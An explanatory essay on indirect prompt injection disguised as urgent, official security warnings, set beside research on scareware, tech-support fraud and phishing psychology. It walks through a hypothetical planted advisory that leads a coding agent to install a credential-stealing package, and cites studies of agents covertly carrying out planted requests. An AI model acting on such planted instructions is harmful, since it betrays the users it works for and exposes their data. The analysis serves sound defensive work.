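# Urgent and official-sounding security messages as a way to manipulate language models

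## What is the question, and what does an agent see when it reads a security warning?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. As it works, it reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as search results, emails, documentation and comments in other people's code. Anyone who can publish a page or send an email can therefore get text to an agent, and attackers use this to plant instructions. A security warning is a good disguise for such an instruction because genuine warnings are urgent, often come from official bodies and include instructions to change something. Sellers of scareware, software that invents a security threat to sell a false remedy, used the same disguise to deceive people long before agents existed.

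There is little doubt that agents sometimes fall for false warnings. It is less clear whether urgent, official wording makes this more likely, or whether an agent would do the same thing after reading the same claim in plain words.

### A failing build

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a build that has stopped working. (A build is the process that turns source code and the outside libraries it uses into a program that runs.) The error message points to a library for reading dates, so the agent searches the web for the message and opens a page about that library. According to the page, every version below a certain number has a critical flaw that lets a stranger run code on the server, and users should replace the library with another package, which the page names. The programmer's request did not mention changing libraries.

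This page could be written in two versions. The neutral version reads like a change log entry, listing the flaw, the affected versions, and the suggested replacement. The urgent, official version contains the same facts and the same request, including the package name, but adds a banner with the name of a security response team, a statement that the replacement is mandatory and already approved for automated tools, a deadline of today, and a warning that customer data is exposed for every hour of delay.

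Finally, suppose that the replacement package belongs to an attacker and steals the programmer's passwords once installed. Nothing on either page reveals whether this is the case or whether the flaw is real and the package is a good substitute.

### How the page reaches the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. To open a web page, the model writes a message addressed to the browser. A program fetches the page and appends its text to the conversation as a new message with the tool role. The model then runs again on the whole conversation, including the new message, and produces the next step.

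When the model picks its next action, the programmer's request and the demand on the web page are both text in a single sequence, called the context. Role labels separate the two, but a file the programmer wrote last week and a stranger's web page can both arrive with the tool label, which doesn't indicate which one to trust. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that agents typically add tool outputs to the context with no explicit mark of trust.

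In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack that this arrangement allows "indirect prompt injection". The attacker plants an instruction in text that the model is likely to retrieve, without ever talking to the model, to make it do something its user did not ask for. The planted text can sit on a public website or in a code repository, arrive by email, or be pasted in by a user who doesn't notice it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so when a model acts on what it reads, processing an untrusted page comes close to running an untrusted program.

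OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early planted texts could be as crude as a direct order to AI agents edited into a Wikipedia article, while the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information. Its example is an email to ChatGPT users that looks like routine correspondence about a staff restructuring. The email says that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, then tells the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, this worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI gives no figure for the same email without the claim of authorization, so a polite request might have worked just as well.

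### Who may give orders

The obvious remedy is to rank the sources of instructions and train models to respect the ranking. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed the version that most later work starts from. It ranks messages from the operator (the business that deploys the agent and sets its general instructions) first, the user's messages second, and tool outputs last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones, and ignore it or refuse if it is misaligned. Misaligned instructions include those that contradict higher-ranked ones and those that have nothing to do with the task.

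Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem for web pages and other tool outputs by treating every instruction found there as misaligned. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the instruction were not there. They acknowledged that a model that never followed lower-ranked text would resist injections but become much worse at following instructions it should follow. Their trained models did sometimes refuse harmless requests. A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranks instructions at five levels instead of three and uses a training penalty that grows with the seriousness of the violation.

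In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI gives tool outputs "no authority" by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. It allows exceptions because agents would be useless without them. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file, which explains how to work with the code, and so implicitly gives that file some authority, while a random web page has none. In cases between these two, the model should follow instructions that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask first when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

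The ranking only partly solves the problem in the failing build. The page has no authority, so the agent has no reason to obey its order to replace the library. But the agent may still believe the claim that the library has a critical flaw, and may well conclude that the programmer would want the library gone. It would then be acting on a false belief, even though it had obeyed only the programmer. OpenAI makes a related point about filters that try to screen out malicious text before an agent reads it. It says that catching a well-developed attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context needed to do so.

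### What a genuine advisory looks like

An agent could avoid the whole problem by disregarding security warnings in retrieved text. The trouble is that many of them are true.

A security advisory is a notice that describes a software flaw, the versions affected and the remedy. GitHub, the largest host of shared source code, keeps a public database of them. Each entry has a unique identifier and may have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared international catalogue. The entry gives the affected package and versions, the earliest version with a fix, and a severity level of low, moderate, high or critical. The level comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose scores run up to 10. Many entries include an estimated probability that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days.

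GitHub reviews some entries for validity and imports others automatically, without checking them. When the package itself is malicious, there is no fixed version to list, so the advice is to remove it and find a substitute. The demand for a different package in the running example therefore resembles legitimate advice.

In December 2025 the maintainers of React (2025), a widely used library for building web interfaces, published an advisory that shows how forceful a true warning can be. A flaw in the library's server components let an attacker with no account or password run any code on the server. The advisory gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, included a heading that read "Immediate Action Required", and listed commands for readers to run. One of these returned users of certain test releases of the Next.js framework to an older version. The maintainers withheld the technical details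 until the fix had spread, so readers had to act before they could see the full evidence. This is normal practice, because the details would also help attackers.

An agent working on an affected website that week would have left the server open to attack if it had dismissed the notice as pushy text. Following the notice mechanically would also have been a mistake. Eight days later, React (2025) disclosed further flaws, and the affected versions included 19.0.1, 19.1.2 and 19.2.1, which React had recommended in good faith as fixed in the first notice.

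Government bodies repeated the December 3 warning in different tones. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in React Server Components and Next.js* advised updating "immediately". *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025), from CERT-EU, the response team for the European Union's institutions, recommended updating "as soon as possible". Both covered the same flaw, so some of the urgency in a genuine advisory comes from the issuer's house style.

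### Evidence, permission and pressure

An urgent security message can give an agent evidence that its claim is true, permission to act on it, and pressure to act. These three come together in ordinary warnings, so they are easy to confuse.

Evidence is whatever makes the claim more probable or lets the reader check it. A version number is evidence because the agent can compare it with the list of libraries in the programmer's project. An identifier is weak evidence until the agent looks it up, because GitHub publishes the format of its identifiers and anyone can type a string that fits.

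Permission comes from the user or the operator, so a page cannot create it by claiming it, as the urgent version does with its line about approval for automated tools. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a study of sellers who plant text to steer shopping and planning assistants, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that the right to publish content does not give the publisher a right to direct the reader's agent. Even real permission is not always enough for the agent to act on. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, where an intruder has added orders to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. Although the user did delegate authority to that page, OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask.

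The remaining element is pressure, which comes from the deadline, the threatened harm and the official tone. The *Model Spec* also covers part of this. Under it, a plea that thousands of people will die unless the model complies should not change how the model interprets its higher-ranking rules.

One might object that the line between evidence and pressure is not clean, and it isn't. If a national agency really issued the warning, that is a good reason to believe it, and if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is a fact about the world. The test is how much more often the wording appears in true warnings than in false ones. In symbols, a phrase $w$ should shift belief according to the ratio

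$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{the warning is true})}{P(w \mid \text{the warning is false})}.$$

A notice on the agency's own website has a high ratio because few impostors can put one there. Anyone can type "urgent" and "official" on an unknown page, so the ratio for those words should be close to one, and it falls below one if impostors are more likely to use them than honest authors are. Such wording is pressure, and an agent that becomes less careful because of it has made a mistake, even when the warning is true.

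The question is whether an agent acts differently when only the pressure changes and the evidence, the request and the permission stay the same. The two versions of the page about the date library are a first attempt at this comparison. Wang and colleagues used a similar design, in which each pair of trials shared the task, the user's profile and the facts about every option, and only the seller's text changed. Their manipulated text raised the share of simulated users who accepted the seller's product by as much as 77.4 percentage points, averaged over the simulated users in one of three test environments. But that text contained extra instructions about what to promote and how, so the result measures the effect of those instructions rather than the effect of added pressure.

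### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted request. In the failing build example, with invented numbers, a tester runs the agent 200 times on the neutral page, and it installs the attacker's package 12 times (6%). In 200 runs on the urgent, official page, it installs the package 30 times (15%). The effect of the wording is the difference, 9 percentage points. The difference could also be negative if the agent had learned to distrust urgent-sounding pages. An agent that never replaces any library would score zero on both pages but leave every React server unpatched, so testers also need to measure how often the agent acts on true warnings.

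Published success rates are hard to compare because studies differ in what they count as a success and as an attempt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 people attacked 13 models from the 2025 generation and succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. This standard is stricter than the one above, which lowers the rate. But the attackers could also read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger, which raises it. Attacks on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet at least one succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios. At rates this low, 200 runs per page would be far too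 few, because if urgent wording doubled the rate from 0.5% to 1%, the tester would expect one success on the neutral page and two on the other.

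## How did fake security warnings make money from people?

Between March 2008 and August 2010, three businesses that sold fake antivirus software took more than $130 million in about 2.3 million sales. In *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software*, Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues (2011) used the businesses' own records to work out their finances. The researchers ran samples of the software in a test system, traced its network traffic to the companies that hosted the servers, and showed them the evidence. The hosts shut the servers down and handed over the data, which covered installations, sales, refunds and conversations with angry customers. To protect police investigations, the researchers called the businesses AV1, AV2 and AV3.

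Only about 2 of every 100 installations led to a sale, but the businesses still made a lot of money because reaching people cost them so little.

### From false alarm to refund

The sellers left most of the distribution to affiliates, independent operators who put the software on as many computers as they could for a commission of 30% to 80% of each sale. AV1's most successful affiliate earned more than $1.8 million in about two months.

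One popular method was a web page that imitated a virus scan, listing infections and linking to a program that would supposedly remove them. To attract visitors, distributors placed advertisements or filled pages with popular search phrases, often about a celebrity's death or a natural disaster. Some installed the software silently, through a browser flaw or on computers they already controlled.

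Once on the computer, the software appeared to be a free trial that could detect threats but not remove them. It displayed repeated alerts, and some versions also blocked files or programs, supposedly to protect the user. The user had to buy a licence key to remove the invented infections. Entering the key switched the alerts off, so the purchase seemed to have worked.

Victims paid by credit card, which made the sellers dependent on payment processors, the firms that pass card transactions from a shop to the card networks. A buyer who felt cheated could ask the bank to reverse the charge (a chargeback), and a processor could drop a seller that attracted too many chargebacks. Some processors helped sellers avoid this by letting them rotate their sales among several accounts so that no single one stood out. These processors took close to 15% of each transaction for "high-risk" accounts.

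The sellers also gave refunds to keep chargebacks down. AV3's main processor froze its account for about a month in March 2009 because of chargebacks. Afterwards AV3 granted more refunds, and its chargebacks fell. Refunds also rose with chargebacks in the daily records. With recent sales held constant, 100 extra chargebacks in a day were associated with about 64 extra refunds at AV1, 123 at AV2 and 72 at AV3. Stone-Gross and colleagues had no equivalent data from honest software firms, so they could not tell whether the pattern is unique to fraud.

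All three businesses ran customer support for a product that did nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Follow the Money* reports that one spent $6,000 to $7,000 a month on this support. Stone-Gross described that as far better than dealing with chargebacks and refunds. When victims complained, support staff usually explained how to remove the software, but warned that the computer was still infected and accused real antivirus companies of slander.

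Fewer than 10% of buyers sought a refund from the three businesses. Krebs on Security (2010), a security news site, examined the records of a different operation and found that only 367 of more than 2,000 victims had tried to reverse the charge. In a second wave of attacks, apparently by the same gang, 163 of 1,678 victims tried.

### What the three businesses earned

| | AV1 | AV2 | AV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
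| Period | January–April 2010 | January 2009–May 2010 | March 2008–August 2010 |
| Installations | 8,403,008 | 6,624,508 | 91,305,640 |
| Sales | 189,342 | 137,219 | 1,969,953 |
| Conversion rate (sales per installation) | 2.25% | 2.07% | 2.16% |
| Licence prices | $49.95–$69.95 | $49.95–$89.95 | $79.90–$99.90 |
| Revenue | $11,303,494 | $5,046,508 | $116,941,854 |
| Revenue per sale | $59.70 | $36.78 | $59.36 |
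| Refunds (share of sales) | 5,669 (3.0%) | 11,681 (8.5%) | 151,553 (7.7%) |
| Chargebacks (share of sales) | 1,544 (0.8%) | 3,024 (2.2%) | 30,743 (1.6%) |

The percentages and revenue per sale are calculated by dividing the study's totals. The study's stated conversion rate for AV1, 2.4%, is slightly higher than the rate calculated from its own counts. At AV2 and AV3, revenue per sale is lower than the price of the cheapest licence. AV2 had the highest rates of refunds and chargebacks, and the researchers attributed this partly to AV2 keeping the same product names for a long time. Complaints about a fake product typically appeared on web forums within three to seven days, and anyone who searched for the product's name could find them.

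The conversion rates are very similar, but they don't show how much the frightening wording contributed, because none of the records compares an alarming alert with a calm one. The 2% rate reflects everything the scams did, including constantly repeating the alerts, blocking programs and making it easy to pay by card.

### Why two buyers in a hundred were enough

Let $c$ be the cost of reaching one person, $v$ the profit from one victim before subtracting that cost, and $p$ the conversion rate, the share of people reached who pay. The average profit per person reached is $pv - c$, so the scheme pays when

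$$p > \frac{c}{v}.$$

AV1 is the easiest case to work through because its revenue per sale matches its price list. An average sale brought in $59.70. Refunds and chargebacks took $2.33 of this, and a processor charging 15% would have taken another $8.96, leaving $v$ at about $48.

For $c$, there is a market price. Caballero, Grier and colleagues, in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, studied services that install a customer's program on other people's computers without their consent. Sellers of fake antivirus software were among the customers. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, such as the United States and Britain, and only $7 or $8 in the least popular regions. At the top price $c$ is 18 cents, and the break-even conversion rate is

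$$\frac{0.18}{48} \approx 0.4\%.$$

AV1 therefore needed about one buyer in 270 installations and got one in 44. This leaves out server and staff costs, but those do not grow much with each additional installation.

In practice, AV1 paid its affiliates by commission, which shifted the risk to them. An affiliate on the lowest commission, 30%, would have earned about $18 from an average sale. If that affiliate had bought installations at 18 cents each, it would have broken even when 1% of them led to a sale, less than half the rate AV1 achieved. Even an earlier estimate of the conversion rate for fake antivirus software, which Stone-Gross and colleagues put at 1.36%, would have been high enough for the affiliate to make a profit.

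Sellers had reason to care about small improvements in wording. By the same arithmetic, if a more persuasive alert had raised AV1's conversion rate by a quarter of a percentage point, it would have brought in about $1 million more in three months, before commissions.

### When an implausible message pays

Some fraudsters send messages that hardly anyone could believe, which is odd if a higher conversion rate is worth so much. The best-known example is the email from a stranger in Nigeria who offers a share of a fortune. Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that the implausibility helps the sender.

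The argument is that a ridiculous story saves the fraudster time by putting off most of the people who would answer and later realize what is going on. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but everyone who answers it needs days or weeks of personal correspondence. The few who still reply to such a story are the ones most likely to pay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each correspondence costs the fraudster $20 and each victim pays $1,000. The fraudster then breaks even if 2% of the people who reply become victims. A plausible email draws 1,000 replies and 10 victims, so the fraudster spends $20,000 to collect $10,000 and loses $10,000. An absurd email draws only 50 replies and 5 victims, but the fraudster spends $1,000 to collect $5,000 and makes $4,000.

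Herley treats this as a classification problem, in which the fraudster must decide whom to pursue without knowing who will pay. In one of his examples, the fraudster gains nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. If one person in ten would pay, the most profitable strategy is to pursue about 82% of those who would pay and 18% of the others. If only one in a hundred would pay, the best strategy is to pursue just 34% of those who would pay and 1.3% of the others. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims by a factor of almost 24, because when potential victims are rare, the losses from pursuing the wrong people use up the profit.

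This is a good explanation of how an absurd message could make money, but there is little evidence that fraudsters write such messages for this reason. Herley reports that 51% of the scam emails on one website mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails succeed, and that inexperienced fraudsters may be copying a familiar format that takes little effort.

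Scareware sellers had little to gain from using crude alerts to put sceptics off. Software handled everything between the installation and the sale, so a user who looked at the alerts for a week and never paid cost the seller no more than one who uninstalled the program at once. The fake scans imitated real antivirus products as closely as possible. Buyers who later demanded their money back did cost the seller something in support, refunds and trouble with the payment processor. A cruder alert might have discouraged some of them, but they were a small minority, and it would have discouraged many profitable buyers too.

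### Phone calls and pasted commands

By the mid-2010s, many false warnings displayed a telephone number instead of a download link. For *Dial One for Scam* (2016), Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis built a program that browsed the web for such pages and found them on 8,698 domains in 250 days. The pages used the logos of well-known software companies or imitated a Windows crash screen, and many kept opening new alerts to stop the visitor from leaving.

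The researchers then called 60 of the numbers, posing as people who knew little about computers. The fraudsters who answered asked for remote access to the computer, "diagnosed" it and offered to repair it for an average of $290.90. They took 17 minutes on average to name a price. Most of their evidence was real output that the victim could not interpret. In 67% of the calls, for example, the fraudster pointed to stopped Windows services, which are normal on any healthy machine. In 40%, the fraudster ran a harmless command that lists files and typed a virus warning that appeared when it finished, as if the computer had found a virus.

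These calls bring back the cost that scareware had avoided. If a 17-minute call cost the call centre $5 (an invented figure), at least 1.7% of callers would have to pay to cover that cost. Herley's argument should therefore apply more strongly here. The pages are still designed to look genuine, but having to phone may already put off enough doubters.

Miramirkhani and colleagues estimated that 142 of the domains had earned more than $9.7 million. They did not measure how many visitors paid, so they used the 2% conversion rate from the fake antivirus study. The estimate is probably too high, because that rate is the share of installations that led to a payment, and many people who see a warning page would leave without calling anyone.

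The official figures are much larger. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 47,794 complaints of tech-support and customer-support fraud in 2025, with $2.13 billion in losses. Only investment fraud and business email compromise, in which criminals use email to divert a company's payments, cost more. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) puts the 2024 count at 36,002. The average loss in 2025 was about $44,700 per complaint, more than 150 times the repair fee in the 2016 study. People who lose a great deal are more likely to report it, so the average exaggerates the typical loss. But some of these frauds now take far more than a repair fee. The FBI also reports about 725 complaints, with $311.8 million in losses, in which couriers collected cash or gold from victims of tech-support and government-impersonation scams.

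A newer form, known as ClickFix, involves neither a sale nor a phone call. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) describes web pages that show visitors a fake error message or a fake test to prove they are human. Clicking a button copies a hidden command, and the page gives instructions for pasting it into a part of the operating system that runs commands. The command installs malicious software, often a program that steals passwords. Because the user runs the command, the attack can get past automated defences. In early 2025 Microsoft saw users run such commands on thousands of devices a month, even on machines with security monitoring. Ready-made kits for building the pages cost $200 to $1,500 a month.

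Early ClickFix pages sent people to a command window that displayed a warning when they pasted several lines at once. Attackers then switched to a different Windows dialog box, and Microsoft suspects the warnings had been deterring victims. In January 2026 Microsoft identified a variant that actually crashes the browser and then offers a fake repair. The FBI's list of crime types has no separate entry for ClickFix, and the total losses from ClickFix are unknown.

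### When the reader is an agent

No comparable sales records have come to light for frauds against agents, so any account of how the business would change is inference.

The clearest difference between human victims and AI agents is in their permissions. A scareware victim had to be frightened enough to enter a card number, and a ClickFix victim has to open an unfamiliar dialog box and paste something into it. Each step gives people a chance to stop. A coding agent may already have access to a command line and the programmer's passwords, so a single bad decision can complete the attack. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a set of tests for agents that browse the web, counts an attack as successful if the agent clicks the attacker's link, because the linked page can carry further instructions. How much an agent's permissions help an attacker depends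 on the operator, who can require the user's approval before the agent installs software or spends money.

Attackers can also retry with little effort. If an agent has a 2% chance of complying each time it reads a message, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. The attempts may not be independent, since an agent that refuses a message once might refuse it every time. But the attacker can run the same model privately and rewrite the message until it works. The attacker also doesn't have to spend time corresponding with doubtful agents, so Herley's reason for using an absurd story doesn't apply.

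A message that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on many others, even if their instructions and tools differ. People are partly protected by their variety. Herley calculated that if the same number of potential victims were divided among 20 different weaknesses instead of all having the same one, the share worth attacking would fall from 34% to about 2%. Millions of copies of one model are closer to the case where everyone has the same weakness. But the developer can fix that weakness in every copy with one update, which nobody could do for the people who believed a fake virus scan.

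## Why do urgency and official authority move people?

Scareware both alarmed people and imitated official sources, so we can't tell from its sales records how much each tactic increased sales. Psychologists have studied urgency and authority in experiments, and the results are more mixed than the usual advice about fraud suggests. Both cues often make people more compliant, but sometimes they make people suspicious instead.

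### Orders from an official

In 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported the best-known experiment on authority. Forty men came to a laboratory at Yale University believing they would help with research on learning. An experimenter in a grey coat told each man to give a stranger in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, and the stranger was working with Milgram. All 40 went to at least 300 volts, and 26 continued to the maximum of 450.

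In later versions of Milgram's experiment, only 9 of 40 participants went up to the maximum shock when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, and none of 20 did when two experimenters gave contradictory orders. Milgram argued that people obey someone they accept as legitimately in charge. If so, they should obey less when that person is far away or when another authority disagrees, and they should be less likely to obey an official-looking web page than an official in the room.

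In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues found that a phone call from a stranger claiming to be a doctor could get nurses to break hospital rules. The caller rang 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and the hospital forbade orders by telephone. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give the drug (actually harmless capsules) before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

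Hofling's caller also said he would reach the ward in about ten minutes and wanted the drug to be working by then. The experiment therefore tested authority and time pressure together, although it is famous as a study of authority.

A decade later, Rank and Jacobson repeated the study with Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. These nurses could judge the order themselves and ask others about it, which probably explains much of the difference.

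Even in Milgram's obedience experiment, other prompts worked better than a blunt command. The experimenter had four scripted replies for participants who hesitated. The first asked them to continue, and the last said they had no other choice. Jerry Burger later ran a shortened version of the experiment, and he and his colleagues reported in 2011 that nobody who heard the last reply continued.

### Rules of thumb and deadlines

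Robert Cialdini, another psychologist, described six principles of persuasion in his book *Influence* (1984), including authority and scarcity. Deferring to experts is usually sensible, so people accept signs of expertise, such as a title or a uniform, in place of the expertise itself. If so, a copied logo should work as well as a real one until somebody checks. The scarcity principle is that people value things more when they are rare or about to run out.

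Scarcity and urgency overlap, but they are not quite the same. An offer that ends tonight threatens the reader with a missed opportunity, while a security deadline threatens the loss of something the reader already has. Phishing studies often use one as a stand-in for the other. (Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to get people to reveal passwords, open harmful links or install malicious software.)

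Frank Stajano, a computer scientist, and Paul Wilson, who recreated confidence tricks for the British television programme *The Real Hustle*, drew seven principles from those tricks in *Understanding Scam Victims* (2011). One is social compliance, the habit of not questioning authority. In one example, fake police officers "arrest" a customer in a jewellery shop for buying a necklace with counterfeit money, and the shopkeeper lets them take both the money and the necklace as evidence. Another, the time principle, holds that people under pressure switch to a way of deciding that involves less reasoning, and that fraudsters set deadlines to cause this. The programme was entertainment, not an experiment, so there is no version of the jewellery trick without the police for comparison.

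Many psychologists describe this switch as a move between two modes of thinking. *Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues, 2015) summarizes these as a "central" mode, in which people analyse the message in detail, and a "peripheral" mode, in which they rely on surface cues and spend less time and effort. Someone reading an email in the central mode might check where a link leads and phone the supposed sender. In the peripheral mode, the same person might click because the email has the right logo and seems to come from the boss.

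Simple rules can be the right choice when time really is short. In 1988, Payne, Bettman and Johnson studied people choosing between gambles under time limits. As the limits tightened, participants first worked faster, then looked at less of the information, and finally changed their method. The researchers' simulations showed that a simple rule could beat a careful method that ran out of time.

A simple calculation shows how a false deadline exploits this. Let $q$ be the probability that a warning is fake, $L$ the loss from obeying a fake warning, and $D$ the damage from delay if the warning is real. If a check would reveal the truth, it is worth making when

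$$qL > (1-q)D.$$

A false deadline can work even without causing fear or haste, because it makes checking look more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one warning in five is fake, obeying a fake one costs $10,000, and delaying a response to a real one costs $500. Acting at once has an expected cost of $2,000 and checking first has an expected cost of $400, so the reader should check. If the fraudster persuades the reader that delay would cost $10,000, the expected cost of checking rises to $8,000, and acting at once looks better. The reader may have reasoned well from a number the fraudster made up. Fear and haste can make matters worse.

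Some evidence suggests that careful thinking protects people. Butavicius and colleagues gave participants a short test of whether they stop to question the first answer that comes to mind. Those who did better on it rated links in fraudulent emails as less safe, with correlations of −0.23 for emails tailored to the recipient and −0.30 for generic ones. Test scores were almost unrelated to ratings of genuine emails, so the better scorers were not simply wary of every email.

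*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two other studies with similar findings. In a 2011 survey of 321 students who had received real phishing emails, those who paid more attention to urgency cues were more likely to respond, while those who paid more attention to the sender and the grammar were less likely to. In a 2023 study of 133 employees in a university's finance division, people in workgroups under more time pressure were more likely to fall for simulated phishing. These findings are all correlations, since none of the three studies imposed a deadline on only some participants.

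### What happens when researchers send the emails

*Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018) analysed nine simulated phishing emails that a large British public-sector organization had sent to about 62,000 employees. People clicked more often when an email contained authority or urgency cues, and authority had the stronger effect. The number of employees makes this result look more precise than it is, because the cues varied between emails and there were only nine of them. The emails also differed in other ways.

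Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, avoided this problem by adding phrases to a single baseline email and assigning the versions at random. The 64 versions covered every combination of Cialdini's six principles, including none of them. The emails directed 2,624 students to a fake university website that asked for their passwords. According to Hydari and colleagues' summary, scarcity made students more likely to hand over a password, but authority made them less likely. Wright and colleagues suggest that people respond better to techniques that leave them a sense of choice. That fits the behaviour of Burger's participants, who stopped when the experimenter told them they had no choice.

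Butavicius and colleagues ran a laboratory study partly because this result conflicted with an experiment by Halevi and colleagues in which authority had worked best. They showed 121 Australian students 12 emails and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each link was safe to click. Four emails were genuine, four were generic phishing emails and four were spear-phishing emails, which contain details chosen for the recipient. For each type of email, one appealed to authority, one to scarcity, one to social proof (the fact that other people had already acted) and one to none of these.

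Links in the authority emails got the highest ratings, 0.32 of a point above those in the scarcity emails. They were only 0.20 of a point above those in the plain emails, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.097). The scarcity emails therefore scored about 0.12 of a point below the plain ones, which accounts for part of authority's lead over scarcity. The study used only one email for each combination of type and technique, so an oddity in a single email could have affected the result.

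Other studies disagree about which cue is stronger. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes an experiment by De Bona and Paci in which employees were more vulnerable to urgency than to authority, the reverse of the British result. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) found that 69.5% of responses to urgent emails were susceptible, compared with 52.9% for emails without urgency, the largest gap for any feature in the study. The study reports a very small p-value but lists Levene's test as the source. That test compares the spread of two groups, not their averages, so the gap is more useful than the p-value.

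In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén combined the results of 48 papers. On average, 21% of recipients complied with the phishing email. Emails that used an established tactic, such as an appeal to authority or urgency, succeeded 2.6 times as often as comparable emails without one (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.7). But this estimate combines several tactics, and only two of the studies explicitly tested them.

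The story in the email seems to matter more. When Sommestad and Karlzén compared different scams sent to the same population, the better one succeeded 5.9 times as often. This figure exaggerates the effect, because they always divided the higher rate by the lower one, so even chance differences pushed the ratio above 1. Some gaps are still too large to dismiss. In an experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli on 7,225 students, a threat about course registration, which students had an obvious reason to care about, got 37.3% of recipients to click, while a credit card scam deceived only 0.3%.

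A common problem in this research is that emails often combine urgency with authority, which makes their effects hard to separate. Hydari and colleagues studied simulated phishing emails that a US university sent to its faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Eight of the first 16 emails were urgent, and seven of those eight also claimed authority. Only two of the eight non-urgent emails did. If authority raised the click rate by 10 percentage points and urgency had no effect, the urgent emails would still have an average click rate 6.25 points higher than the others. A researcher who recorded only urgency would wrongly attribute the difference to urgency. Any test therefore has to treat the two as separate variables and include some messages that are only urgent and some that are only official.

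### When pressure looks like fraud

Butavicius and colleagues measured how well people could tell phishing emails from genuine ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Appeals to authority or scarcity made generic phishing emails easier to detect. Participants scored 0.67 when the emails used no persuasion technique, 0.72 with authority and 0.82 with scarcity. In spear phishing emails, which are tailored to the recipient, the same appeals made the fraud harder to detect. Participants scored 0.59 with no technique, 0.51 with scarcity and 0.50 with authority.

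The researchers suggest that people may have seen so many pushy generic emails that they have learned to resist them, or that pressure may look out of place when the rest of the message has nothing to do with the reader. Under either explanation, the suspicious reader is sensibly treating pressure as a sign of fraud.

Readers' explanations were divided in the same way. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails about the jobs of 180 US workers. The workers ranked the emails and explained what was convincing and unconvincing about those they ranked highest and lowest. Of the 82 comments that judged urgency, 43 (52.4%) were positive and 39 were negative. Some readers thought a deadline made the email more realistic, while others took it as a warning sign. One asked, "Why must this be urgent?" Comments on the sender and signs of authority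 were more often negative (84) than positive (61).

The even split on urgency is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey asked everyone for reasons on both sides, so comments on a cue with no consistent effect would tend to split about evenly. The format could still reveal a clear preference, since two-thirds of the comments on personal details were positive. Participants also knew that every email was simulated phishing, which probably made them more suspicious. GPT-4o determined which emails would be urgent, so Francia and colleagues could not compare the same email with and without a deadline.

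In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a small study of text messages, 8 of 25 participants brought up urgent wording. Six said it made them less likely to click, and two said it made them more likely to. One of those two was reacting to a warning of suspicious activity on a university account and wanted to fix the problem immediately.

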